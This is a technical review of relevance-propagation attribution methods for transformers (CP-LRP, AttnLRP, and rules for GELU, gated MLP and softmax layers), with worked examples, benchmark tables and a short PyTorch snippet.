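Seven of the nine datasets contain text, which Ali and colleagues classified with fine-tuned BERT models. The text datasets include film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), tweets labeled for emotion, hate speech and sentiment, and lines of conversation labeled for sentiment (Meld-S) or emotion (Semaine). The other two contain graphs, on which they trained a two-layer Graphormer, a transformer for graph data. BACE contains molecules that may inhibit an enzyme, and MNIST contains handwritten digits cut into patches.

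Ali and colleagues first checked conservation by plotting the model's output against the sum of the input scores for each example. With both remedies applied, the points for SST-2 and MNIST lie close to the diagonal. With plain gradient-times-input they do not, and on MNIST the sums are almost anticorrelated with the output. Ali and colleagues call this anticorrelation surprising and do not explain it, but the sign reversal in models that normalize before each block could produce it. They attribute the small remaining errors of their own method to biases in linear layers, but the GELUs in BERT must contribute too.

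The faithfulness tests are the restoring and pruning tests from the first section. For graphs, Ali and colleagues add or remove nodes instead of tokens. The table gives the area under the restoring curve, where higher is better:

| Dataset | Gradient-times-input | Attention weights constant | Normalization scale constant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | .920 | .911 | .935 | .939 |
| SST-2 | .847 | .855 | .907 | .908 |
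| Tweets, emotion | .652 | .675 | .735 | .750 |
| Tweets, hate | .772 | .797 | .829 | .838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | .651 | .668 | .710 | .713 |
| Meld-S | .591 | .594 | .632 | .635 |
| Semaine | .529 | .544 | .593 | .606 |
| BACE | .646 | .645 | .702 | .707 |
| MNIST | .942 | .942 | .947 | .948 |

The combination is best on every dataset, both in this test and in pruning. Most of the gain comes from the constant normalization scale. Averaged over the nine datasets, it adds .049 alone, constant attention weights add .009 alone, and both together add .055. On SST-2, constant attention weights add only .001 once the scale is constant. On IMDB, they lower the score when used alone.

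In the pruning test, where lower error is better, the attention remedy contributes more on SST-2. The error falls from 2.10 to 1.78 with the constant scale and to 1.56 with both remedies. The attention remedy alone beats plain gradient-times-input on six of the nine datasets. It does slightly worse on BACE and tweet sentiment, and clearly worse on Meld-S, where the error rises from 1.57 to 1.69.

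These numbers fit the idea that conservation matters. Normalization destroys nearly all the relevance that passes through it and attention only some, and the normalization remedy helps more than the attention remedy. Both tests depend only on the order of the scores, so the remedies must have changed the ranking as well as restoring the total. However, the attention remedy on its own leaves every normalization layer broken, so its poor results are weak evidence against conserving relevance in attention. The experiment compares constant factors with the plain gradient, not with another way of conserving relevance, so it cannot separate the benefit of the right total from the benefit of dropping the derivative of $s$. The results have no error estimates, so the differences of .001 cannot be interpreted.

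Plain gradient-times-input was a stronger baseline than its theoretical faults suggest. In the restoring test, it did better on six of the nine datasets than the later method by Chefer's group, which combines attention weights with their gradients.

### What the constants hide

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that treating the attention weights as constant gives zero relevance to the weights, the queries and the keys. The scores can show which tokens a head read from, but not why it read from them. In the sentence "John and Mary went out, and John gave a book to", the second "John" is the reason to look for the other name. If the model uses it only to direct attention to "Mary", it receives no relevance from that step.

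The omission can turn a ranking around even in a tiny head. In the second row of the attention table, the matching scores are 2 and 0, the values are 1 and 4, and the output is 1.36. Masking the first token sends all the attention to the second and raises the output to 4:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −2.64 | 0.36 |
| Gradient-times-input, keys and values | 0.25 | 0.48 |
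| Attention weights constant | 0.88 | 0.48 |

The first token lowers the output by drawing attention away from a larger value. Treating the attention weights as constant ignores this effect, so the first token gets the higher score, though the two scores still sum to the output. The gradient-times-input scores, including the query's share of −0.63, sum to only a small fraction of the output, but they rank the tokens in the same order as leave-one-out. Experiments are needed to show how often such cases arise in trained models.

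Ali and colleagues used their method to explain the difference between the positive and negative outputs of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews. They compared the relevance of names and found no consistent difference between female and male ones. "Lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed most strongly towards a positive prediction, while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" pushed towards a negative one. They avoided inserting names into template sentences because such text may be unlike the training data. But the method gives a name no score for changing the prediction by redirecting attention to other words, so low relevance doesn't prove that the model ignores the name.

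Holding the normalization scale constant also gives entropy neurons in language models almost no relevance for their effect on the prediction's confidence. These neurons write mostly into directions that the unembedding ignores. They change the confidence by changing the length of the vector, and so the scale. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that removing their effect from GPT-2 models without LayerNorm left the prediction error virtually unchanged, so they depend on the normalization to work.

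Achtibat and colleagues credit the two constants with a considerable improvement over earlier LRP variants, but they object that stopping relevance at the softmax and the normalization avoids the non-linear operations instead of finding rules for them.

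## 2023 to 2024: relevance through the MLP's GELU and gated units

Ali and colleagues fixed relevance propagation through the attention head and the normalization layer but kept the ordinary gradient for the MLP, so every GELU still passed back too much or too little relevance. Arras and colleagues write that *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply LRP to a complete transformer, including the MLP.

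Eberle and colleagues studied whether people explain a decision by contrasting it with an alternative, such as why a biography describes a nurse and not a physician. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes, on four English text-classification datasets, and explained the predictions with LRP, gradient-times-input and a method based on the size of the gradient. Contrastive and non-contrastive explanations agreed closely and matched human annotations on 100 biographies equally well. These findings concern contrast, so the case for sending relevance through the MLP rests on the rule itself and on later ablations, which swap one component at a time.

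### One MLP layer by hand

Here is an MLP with two inputs, two GELU neurons and one output:

$$z_1=x_1-2x_2+1,\qquad z_2=-x_1+x_2,\qquad y=2\,\mathrm{GELU}(z_1)-3\,\mathrm{GELU}(z_2)$$

At $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$ the neurons' inputs are $z_1=1$ and $z_2=-1$. Their activations are 0.841 and −0.159, and the output is $1.68+0.48=2.16$. Relevance travels back in three steps:

1. The epsilon rule on the output layer gives 1.68 to the first neuron and 0.48 to the second. The second neuron's relevance is positive because a negative activation times a negative weight raises the output.
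2. The identity rule passes both numbers through the GELU unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the function has one input and one output, so the relevance has only one place to go.
3. The epsilon rule on the first layer divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to the terms of its sum. The first neuron's terms are 2, −2 and a bias of 1, so its 1.68 becomes 3.37 for $x_1$, −3.37 for $x_2$ and 1.68 for the bias. The second neuron's terms are −2 and 1, which sum to −1, so its 0.48 becomes 0.95 for $x_1$ and −0.48 for $x_2$.

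The inputs receive relevance of 4.32 and −3.84 and the bias receives 1.68, so the bias absorbs more than three quarters of the output of 2.16. Achtibat and colleagues count the bias's share as preserved, because a bias can be treated as an extra neuron with the value 1, but this relevance does not reach the tokens. Arras and colleagues point out that token scores add up to the logit only when every bias in the model is zero, and suggest setting the biases to zero to check an LRP implementation.

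There are two ways to reassign the bias's share to the inputs, and both can fail. The first leaves the bias out of the sum and divides by the total of the input terms, which is $2-2=0$ for the first neuron. With slightly different inputs, the total could be negative while $z_1$ is positive, and every score would change sign. The second, suggested by Bach and colleagues, spreads the share over the inputs. This gives relevance even to an input of zero, and the layer below would then have to divide that relevance by zero. For these reasons, Achtibat and colleagues do not redistribute the bias's share in linear layers.

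### What the identity rule changes

If the relevance of an activation $a=\mathrm{GELU}(z)$ is $a$ times the derivative of the output with respect to it, gradient-times-input multiplies that relevance by

$$\frac{z\,\mathrm{GELU}'(z)}{\mathrm{GELU}(z)}=\frac{z\,\Phi(z)+z^2\varphi(z)}{z\,\Phi(z)}=1+\frac{z\,\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

The identity rule always multiplies the relevance by 1. The table gives the gradient's factor at several inputs for GELU and SiLU. SiLU is $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and its factor is $1+z\,(1-\sigma(z))$.

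| $z$ | GELU($z$) | Slope of GELU | Gradient's factor, GELU | Gradient's factor, SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.046 | −0.085 | −3.75 | −0.76 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 | −0.53 | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | −0.154 | 0.133 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 1.085 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 1.012 | 1.01 | 1.14 |

The gradient passes back somewhat too much relevance for positive inputs and too little for negative ones. The relevance changes sign below the input where the function is lowest, near −0.75 for GELU and −1.28 for SiLU.

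The factors far below zero look alarming, but they apply to activations that are themselves close to zero. In absolute terms, the gradient's error at one GELU is

$$z^2\varphi(z)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

The first part, $z^2\varphi(z)$, is never negative, so the sign of the error depends only on whether the neuron's activation raises or lowers the output. Errors from different neurons can therefore cancel. The term peaks at 0.29 for $z=\pm1.41$ and falls toward zero on either side of each peak. If the small MLP's output were $\mathrm{GELU}(z_1)-\mathrm{GELU}(z_2)$, which equals 1, gradient-times-input would give the two neurons 1.08 and −0.08, while the identity rule would give them 0.84 and 0.16. Both pairs sum to 1, so checking the layer's total would not reveal a problem with either.

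The rule used at an activation function can change how much relevance a token's position holds and which entries of its vector hold it, but it cannot move relevance between positions, because the MLP processes each one separately. The attention layers below then spread that relevance over the tokens, so a different rule at the GELU can reorder the input scores.

### The identity rule as a slope

As Ancona and colleagues showed, passing relevance through an activation unchanged amounts to gradient-times-input with the ratio $g(z)/z$ in place of the tangent slope. Arras and colleagues implement this by rewriting the activation function $g$ as

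$$\hat a=z\cdot\left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{detached}}$$

which has the same value as $g(z)$ but the ratio as its derivative. The ratio is $\Phi(z)$ for GELU and $\sigma(z)$ for SiLU. Each function is thus its own input multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, and the identity rule holds that gate constant, as CP-LRP does with the attention weight.

Since the ratio of output to input never exceeds 1, relevance cannot explode at a GELU as it does at a sigmoid, where the ratio is about 50 at an input of 0.01. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to the functions' values at zero. When a function outputs zero for an input of zero, that output contributes nothing to the next layer and receives no relevance, so the rule assigns none to the input.

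In code, the change is one line per activation function:

```python
import torch

def gelu(z):
    return z * torch.special.ndtr(z).detach()   # ndtr is Phi

x = torch.tensor([2., 1.], requires_grad=True)
a1 = gelu(x[0] - 2 * x[1] + 1)
a2 = gelu(x[1] - x[0])
y = 2 * a1 - 3 * a2                             # 2.16, as before
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(y, x)
x.detach() * grad                               # 4.32, -3.84
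```

The ratio $g(z)/z$ is also DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier for a neuron whose input is zero in the reference run, because $g(0)=0$:

$$\frac{g(z)-g(0)}{z-0}=\frac{g(z)}{z}$$

The Rescale slope depends on the reference input. With a reference of −1 and an input of 1, the neuron's output rises from −0.159 to 0.841, so the slope is 0.5. At $z=1$, the identity rule's slope is 0.84 and the tangent's is 1.08.

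The two rules match only when the neuron's reference value is zero, and a reference of zero at the network's input does not guarantee that. In the small MLP, the reference input (0, 0) gives $z_1 = 1$ because of its bias. The actual input also gives $z_1 = 1$, so the Rescale rule uses the tangent slope there. In a network with no biases, an input of zeros makes every later activation zero, so the two rules agree at every GELU or SiLU. The table compares the methods on the small MLP. Leave-one-out sets one input to zero at a time.

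| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rule | 4.32 | −3.84 | 1.68 | 2.16 |
| Gradient-times-input | 3.83 | −4.08 | 2.17 | 1.92 |
| Rescale rule, reference input (0, 0) | 5.29 | −4.81 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Leave-one-out | 5.00 | −3.97 | | |

The Rescale total is the rise in output from 1.68 at the reference to 2.16. All four methods agree on the signs and the order. The Rescale rule comes closest to leave-one-out for $x_1$, and gradient-times-input comes closest for $x_2$, narrowly ahead of the identity rule. In this example, the only reason to prefer the identity rule is its total.

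### A neuron on the wrong side of the minimum

Bach and colleagues had defended passing relevance unchanged through activation functions that increase monotonically and pass through the origin. GELU passes through the origin but is not monotonic. Below about −0.75, its output falls as its input rises, yet the ratio of output to input, $\Phi(z)$, is positive everywhere. A rule that conserves relevance at a neuron in this range may therefore misrepresent the effect of changing the neuron's input.

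The second neuron of the small MLP, at $z_2=-1$, is such a case. It adds 0.48 to the output through its weight of −3. Its input is the sum of −2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, and it has no bias. The table follows this neuron alone:

| | Term from $x_1$ | Term from $x_2$ | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when removed | 3.00 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Identity rule | 0.95 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Gradient-times-input | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
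| RevealCancel rule | 1.57 | −1.09 | 0.48 |

Conservation guarantees here that the identity rule gives the exact effect of removing the neuron's whole input. The rule also gives $x_1$ the right sign, but it gives $x_2$ the wrong one. Removing the term from $x_2$ moves the neuron's input from −1 to −2, where the GELU is closer to zero, so the output falls. The gradient gives the opposite signs. It is right for small changes and for removing $x_2$, but it gives $x_1$ a negative score even though removing that term lowers the output by 3 units.

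No slope supplied by the activation rule can give both scores the same sign as leave-one-out, because the epsilon rule multiplies both terms by the same number. Removing the term from $x_1$ moves the neuron's input from −1 to 1, where GELU's average slope is 0.5. Removing the term from $x_2$ moves it from −1 to −2, where the average slope is −0.11.

Whether the identity rule's −0.48 for $x_2$ counts as an error also depends on the comparison. With $x_1$ present, the term from $x_2$ raises the output by 0.34. Without $x_1$, the same term would bring the neuron's input to 1 and lower the output by 2.52. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule averages the two effects and gives −1.09, which is also negative. A leave-one-out test would still count both rules' values as errors.

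So the objection holds for individual neurons, and it applies equally to the tangent and the ratio. Its importance in a trained model depends on how many influential neurons have inputs between roughly −3 and −0.75. Below that range, the GELU is so flat that the term matters little unless removing it brings the neuron's input back above zero.

### Gated units

In a SwiGLU layer, each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the same vector, one of which first passes through a SiLU:

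$$h=\mathrm{SiLU}(u)\,v=\sigma(u)\,u\,v$$

The identity rule holds $\sigma(u)$ constant and leaves the product $uv$, for which gradient-times-input counts the output twice. The uniform rule halves the result. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion at the actual input. Each factor's first-order term is $uv$, so the two terms sum to $2uv$ and leave a remainder of $-uv$. Spreading the remainder equally over the factors gives each of them

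$$uv-\tfrac12uv=\tfrac12uv$$

A product of $N$ factors gives each one $1/N$ of the relevance by the same argument. The Shapley values with a baseline of zero are the same, and so are the shares that DeepLIFT assigns to a product with a reference of zero. For a SwiGLU neuron, the two rules together give

$$R_u=R_v=\tfrac12R_h$$

Arras and colleagues implement the halving by detaching half of the product $h$. The forward pass computes $\tfrac12h+[\tfrac12h]_{\text{detached}}$, which equals $h$ but has half its gradient.

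The other option is to treat $\mathrm{SiLU}(u)$ as a constant gate and send all the relevance to $v$. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gated MLPs, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP this way for their comparisons. This option also conserves relevance and follows the same logic as signal-take-all, the rule that worked well for LSTMs.

The analogy with LSTM gates is imperfect because an LSTM gate lies between 0 and 1, as does an attention weight, while $\mathrm{SiLU}(u)$ has no upper limit. When $u$ is large, $\mathrm{SiLU}(u)$ is close to $u$, so the neuron computes roughly $uv$ and either factor could be treated as the signal.

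Suppose that the vector entering the MLP carries information from two earlier tokens. The first token supplies all of $u=2$ and the second all of $v=3$, so $h=1.76\times3=5.28$. If the output is $h$ itself, the scores are:

| Method | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate constant | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| Identity and uniform rules | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Gradient-times-input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
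| Leave-one-out | 5.28 | 5.28 | |

Removing either token brings $h$ to zero, so the first token matters as much as the second, but holding the gate constant gives the first token no relevance. Gradient-times-input more than doubles the total relevance but ranks the tokens almost as leave-one-out does. However, the increase applies only to relevance that passes through the MLP, and it compounds with depth, so tokens that act through several MLPs gain relevance relative to the others.

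State-space models, which process text with a recurrent memory instead of attention, also have gates. MambaLRP (2024) extends LRP to these models. According to Arras and colleagues, it too modifies the forward pass so that gradient-times-input gives LRP scores.

### Evidence from ablations

Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP in every layer and replaced its rules with those of AttnLRP, one type of layer at a time. They ran two deletion tests on LLaMA 2-7b, each with 4,000 texts. One used film reviews, for which they trained a final classification layer on the frozen model, and the other used next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles of 512 tokens. The score in each test is the area between its two deletion curves. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, the score is how often the token with the highest relevance lies inside the marked answer on SQuAD v2.

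| Rules | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP in every layer | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP rules in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| The same, and in the gated MLP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | |
| The same, and in the routing layer | | | 0.96 | |

Changing the rule in the gated MLP raised the two deletion scores by 0.41 and 1.44, with standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.13. This gain is slightly larger than the gain from attention on film reviews and slightly smaller on Wikipedia. The MLP rule was only added after the attention rules, so the size of its gain is specific to that order. The deletion test replaces a token's embedding with zeros, and the identity and uniform rules also implicitly measure from zero. This shared baseline may favour them over a method that keeps the gate at its actual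 value.

No step in the table replaces a non-conserving rule with a conserving one. In the MLP row, holding the gate constant and splitting relevance equally between the factors both conserve relevance, so the gain comes from giving the gate's input a share. The other two steps lose some conservation, because AttnLRP's softmax rule lets a bias term absorb part of the relevance. They change the rule in attention and in Mixtral's routing layer, which uses a softmax to weight the outputs of several alternative MLPs. The gain from the routing layer was almost as large as the one from attention.

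The ablation also doesn't test the identity rule on its own. Achtibat and colleagues describe Flan-T5's MLPs as plain linear layers with a GELU between them. CP-LRP and AttnLRP presumably use the same rules for these layers, so the Flan-T5 column has no MLP entry. In LLaMA 2, the ablation adds the identity rule at the SiLU together with the uniform rule, because no relevance reaches the SiLU while the gate is held constant. A direct test would keep every other rule fixed and change only the slope, from $\Phi(z)$ to the tangent's.

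Gradient-times-input scored 0.12 and 0.18 on the LLaMA 2 deletion tests, barely better than random scores. The gap between it and the propagation rules is much larger than any gap in the table, but it combines the effects of the normalization layers, the attention heads, the doubled products and the SiLU. Ali and colleagues had already found that the normalization layers accounted for most of the improvement in BERT models.

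ALTI-Logit, a method from 2023, does not propagate relevance through the MLP. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the method holds attention weights and normalization scales constant, as CP-LRP does, but stops at each MLP and records the MLP's contribution separately. Apart from biases, the logit is then the sum of the token scores and the MLP contributions at the final position, so the total is conserved but part of the logit is not assigned to any token. In their comparison with annotated evidence, ALTI-Logit still did better than LRP on GPT-2 models, although the two methods also differ in how they combine the layers.

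### Vision transformers and the MLP's linear layers

The activation function is not the only part of an MLP where the choice of rule matters. Vision transformers, which classify images cut into patches, give noisy heatmaps under the epsilon rule. Achtibat and colleagues therefore used the gamma rule in the convolution that reads the image and in the linear layers outside attention, most of which belong to the MLPs. GELU neurons can have negative inputs, so they used a version of the rule that inflates whichever terms agree in sign with the neuron's sum:

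$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^{\pm}}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k z_{kj}^{\pm}}\,R_j$$

The rule uses the plus sign, which selects the positive terms, when $z_j$ is positive, and the minus sign otherwise. For the neuron with terms −2 and 1, $\gamma=0.05$ changes the shares from 2 and −1 to 1.91 and −0.91. The change is small in one layer, but the rule damps cancelling terms in every layer of the backward pass.

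On 3,200 ImageNet images, a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches (ViT-B-16) gave these deletion scores:

| Rule in the linear layers outside attention | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| Gamma | 6.06 | 6.19 |

Switching from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule more than doubles the score, while switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP adds little. Both rules conserve relevance apart from biases, so the improvement again comes from distributing the same total better. Achtibat and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by grid search (0.25 for the convolution and 0.05 for the linear layers) and caution that other models may need other values. They kept the epsilon rule for language models, where they saw no comparable noise, possibly because text consists of discrete tokens.

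## 2024 to 2025: AttnLRP carries relevance through the softmax and the attention weights

CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant, so the queries and keys that produce those weights get no relevance. To include them, Achtibat and colleagues use one rule for the two products in an attention head (queries with keys, and attention weights with values) and another for the softmax between them.

### Products and normalization

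The uniform rule splits the relevance of a product equally among its factors. It follows from the Taylor expansion given earlier for gated MLPs, and also from Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over all orders in which the factors can change, one at a time, from zero to their actual values. The product stays at zero until the last factor changes, so that factor contributes the whole product. Each of $N$ factors comes last in $1/N$ of the orders, so its average share is $1/N$.

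The equal split depends on using zero as the reference. If the reference is 1 for both factors, the product $2\times3$ is 5 above its reference value, and the factors 2 and 3 receive Shapley values of 2 and 3. Zero is also an odd reference for an attention weight, because a softmax never outputs it. AttnLRP adopts the framework of Montavon and colleagues, who had allowed only reference points that the layer below could produce.

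Each entry of a head's output is a sum of products, $O_{jp}=\sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$. Here $A_{ji}$ is the weight that position $j$ puts on position $i$, and $V_{ip}$ is entry $p$ of the value vector at position $i$. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of $O_{jp}$ among the terms of the sum, and the uniform rule then halves each term:

$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}$$

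The formula for $V_{ip}$ is the same except that it sums over $j$. In the earlier head with matching scores of 2 and 0 and values of 4 and 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the output is 3.64. The first weight and the first value each receive a relevance of 1.76, and the second weight and the second value each receive 0.06.

For normalization, Achtibat and colleagues keep the treatment of Ali and colleagues but derive it differently. They write the division as $f_j(x)=x_j/g(x)$, where $g$ is the standard deviation or the root mean square, and expand it around $x=0$ instead of around the actual input. At zero, $g$ equals $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and its own derivative vanishes, so

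$$f_j(0)=0,\qquad \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{0}=\frac{\delta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

with $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Output $j$ has only one non-zero term, the one for input $j$. If no bias takes a share, that input receives all the relevance, which is the identity rule.

This expansion is a very poor approximation. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, the first-order term is about a thousand times the true output. Dividing by the sum of the terms removes the error, because there is only one term. The expansion therefore shows which input should get the relevance, but it does not independently justify the amount.

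### The softmax rule

For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues expand at the actual input. Write $x_i$ for the matching scores, $s_i$ for the attention weights and $R'_i$ for the relevance of each weight. The derivative of weight $j$ with respect to score $i$ is $s_j(\delta_{ij}-s_i)$, so

$$R_i=\sum_j x_i\,\frac{s_j(\delta_{ij}-s_i)}{s_j}\,R'_j=x_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Suppose three tokens have matching scores of 2, 0 and 0. Their weights are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. If all the relevance, one unit, is assigned to the first weight, the first score receives $2\times(1-0.787)=0.43$. The other two scores receive nothing because they are zero. The missing 0.57 goes to the bias term of the expansion, which collects everything the first-order terms leave out.

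Relevance can also grow or change sign. If the unit of relevance is assigned to the second weight, the first score receives $2\times(0-0.787)=-1.57$. The negative sign makes sense because a high first score takes attention away from the second token.

Adding 1 to every matching score leaves the weights unchanged, since a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. The total relevance stays at 0.43, but the individual relevances change from (0.43, 0, 0) to (0.64, −0.11, −0.11). Adding 100 instead gives (21.73, −10.65, −10.65). Two models that differ only in such an offset compute the same function but get different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to this kind of dependence on implementation.

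Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss of relevance by noting that a softmax outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ tokens even when all its inputs are zero. They argue that this acts like a built-in bias, which should keep its share of the relevance. Ali and colleagues, by contrast, had argued that a linear version of a non-linear function should usually have no bias term.

The built-in constant accounts for only part of the lost relevance, and the rest is approximation error. In the example the constant is 0.333, or 42% of the first weight. A bias of that size would leave 0.58 of the relevance for the scores, but the rule leaves 0.43. The gap widens as the softmax saturates. With scores of 6 and 0, the constant is about half of the first weight, but the rule passes back only 1.5% of that weight's relevance. AttnLRP therefore keeps the weakness of gradient-times-input on a saturated softmax. In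 the sentence about John and Mary, a head that puts nearly all its attention on "Mary" would still give the second "John" almost no relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues count the bias's share of the relevance as preserved, as they do for linear layers. Arras and colleagues, from the same institute, accept the comparison with a bias but write that the rule does not conserve relevance between the softmax's outputs and inputs. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, but only relevance that passes back to the softmax's inputs can reach the tokens.

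### Why not force the softmax to conserve?

There are three obvious ways to keep the total at 1. The table shows the result of each on the example, with all the relevance on the first weight, before and after adding 1 to every matching score.

| Rule | Scores 2, 0, 0 | Scores 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.43, 0, 0 | 0.64, −0.11, −0.11 |
| Identity rule | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bias's share spread evenly | 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 |
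| Bias left out | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5, −0.25, −0.25 |

The identity rule looks best here because the offset does not affect it, but it causes a problem one layer further down. A matching score near zero can still produce a sizeable weight with sizeable relevance. If a score of 0.001 is the sum of 1 and −0.999 and has a relevance of 0.1, the epsilon rule gives the two terms relevances of 100 and −99.9. Spreading the bias's share evenly makes relevance explode in the same way.

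Leaving out the bias can reverse the signs of the relevances. With the unit of relevance on the second weight, the first-order terms sum to a negative number, although the weight is positive. Dividing by that sum gives the first score a relevance of +1, even though that score lowers the second weight.

Achtibat and colleagues show the explosion in a model that answers the question "How high did they climb in 1922?" from a Wikipedia text on Mount Everest. They explain the digit that the model produces after "reached 8,". Under AttnLRP and CP-LRP, relevance values lie between −4 and 4. Under the identity rule and even spreading, they reach $\pm10^{15}$, and the heatmaps look like random noise. AttnLRP gives the correct token the highest score, whereas CP-LRP puts much of its relevance on the marker that opens the text. This single example shows that a rule can conserve relevance at the softmax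 and still make the explanation in the layers below useless.

### How much relevance a head passes back

The loss in the softmax has a simple form. If $c_i$ is the relevance of weight $i$ per unit of weight, so that $R'_i=s_ic_i$, then the relevance that reaches the matching scores is

$$\sum_i R_i=\sum_i s_ix_ic_i-\Big(\sum_i s_ix_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i s_ic_i\Big)=\mathrm{Cov}(x,c)$$

where the covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. Ali and colleagues found the same kind of covariance when they calculated how gradient-times-input breaks conservation. In AttnLRP the uniform rule first sends half of the head's output to the values and half to the weights. Only the covariance then gets past the softmax. For two tokens with one-number values, where the output is the quantity to explain:

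| Matching scores | Values | Output | To the values | To queries and keys | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 4 and 1 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 1.51 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 and 4 | 1.36 | 0.68 | −0.31 | 0.99 |
| 6 and 0 | 4 and 1 | 3.99 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 1.97 |
| 2 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The last row supports the rule. Both tokens carry the same value, so the matching scores don't affect the output, and the rule gives them no relevance. A conserving softmax rule would have to give them 2 units.

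The values determine the whole output in that row but receive only half the relevance, because the uniform rule sends the other half to the weights. CP-LRP gives the values all 4 units. AttnLRP loses about half the relevance in each head with saturated weights, so it underweights a token that acts through a chain of such heads relative to one that acts along the direct path.

The second row is the case in which CP-LRP ranked the tokens in the wrong order. The table adds AttnLRP to the methods compared there:

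| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0 | 1.36 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.63 | 0.10 |
| AttnLRP | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.16 | 0.36 |
| Leave-one-out | −2.64 | 0.36 | | |

AttnLRP moves the first token's score in the right direction but still ranks that token slightly above the second. This happens because it halves relevance twice on the way to a key but only once on the way to a value, so the effect of redirecting attention has half the weight, relative to the effect of the content, that it has in the gradient.

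### Results on language and vision models

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with a wider set of methods on the tests from the previous section. The two question-answering columns show how often the highest-scoring token lies inside the marked answer. The other columns show deletion scores for LLaMA 2-7b on the two text datasets and for ViT-B-16 on ImageNet. Three of the methods work with attention weights: rollout, gradient-weighted rollout (the later method by Chefer's group) and AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and records the effect.

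| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 1.54 |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.31 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 2.60 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
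| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | | | | | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 6.19 |

AttnLRP ranks first on every test, with one tie. Its lead over CP-LRP on the two LLaMA 2 tests is far larger than the standard errors. On the vision transformer, most of the gain comes from the gamma rule, as the previous section showed.

In these results, better conservation does not consistently go with better performance. CP-LRP conserves relevance in attention and AttnLRP does not, yet AttnLRP performs better. Gradient-weighted rollout, which discards negative values and has no total to preserve, beats CP-LRP on Wikipedia. Gradient-times-input also beats CP-LRP on the Mixtral questions.

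The question-answering columns measure how well a method finds the annotated answer, which is plausibility, not faithfulness. The second plausibility measure is the overlap between positively scored tokens and the marked answer. On Mixtral, AtMan scores 0.83 on this measure and AttnLRP scores 0.72. Gradient-weighted rollout drops to 0.40 because it spreads small positive scores over the background.

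Achtibat and colleagues developed the winning method, but they did tune the settings of AtMan, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and the rollout methods on part of the data. They ran integrated gradients with the default of 20 steps between the reference and the input, which may be too few for a model this deep. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by rerunning the model on altered inputs, scored 4.71 on the vision transformer with 2,000 samples per image. They left it out for the language models because it needs too much computation. Arras and colleagues later found that AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on subject-verb agreement in BERT and Llama 3 but worse in GPT-2.

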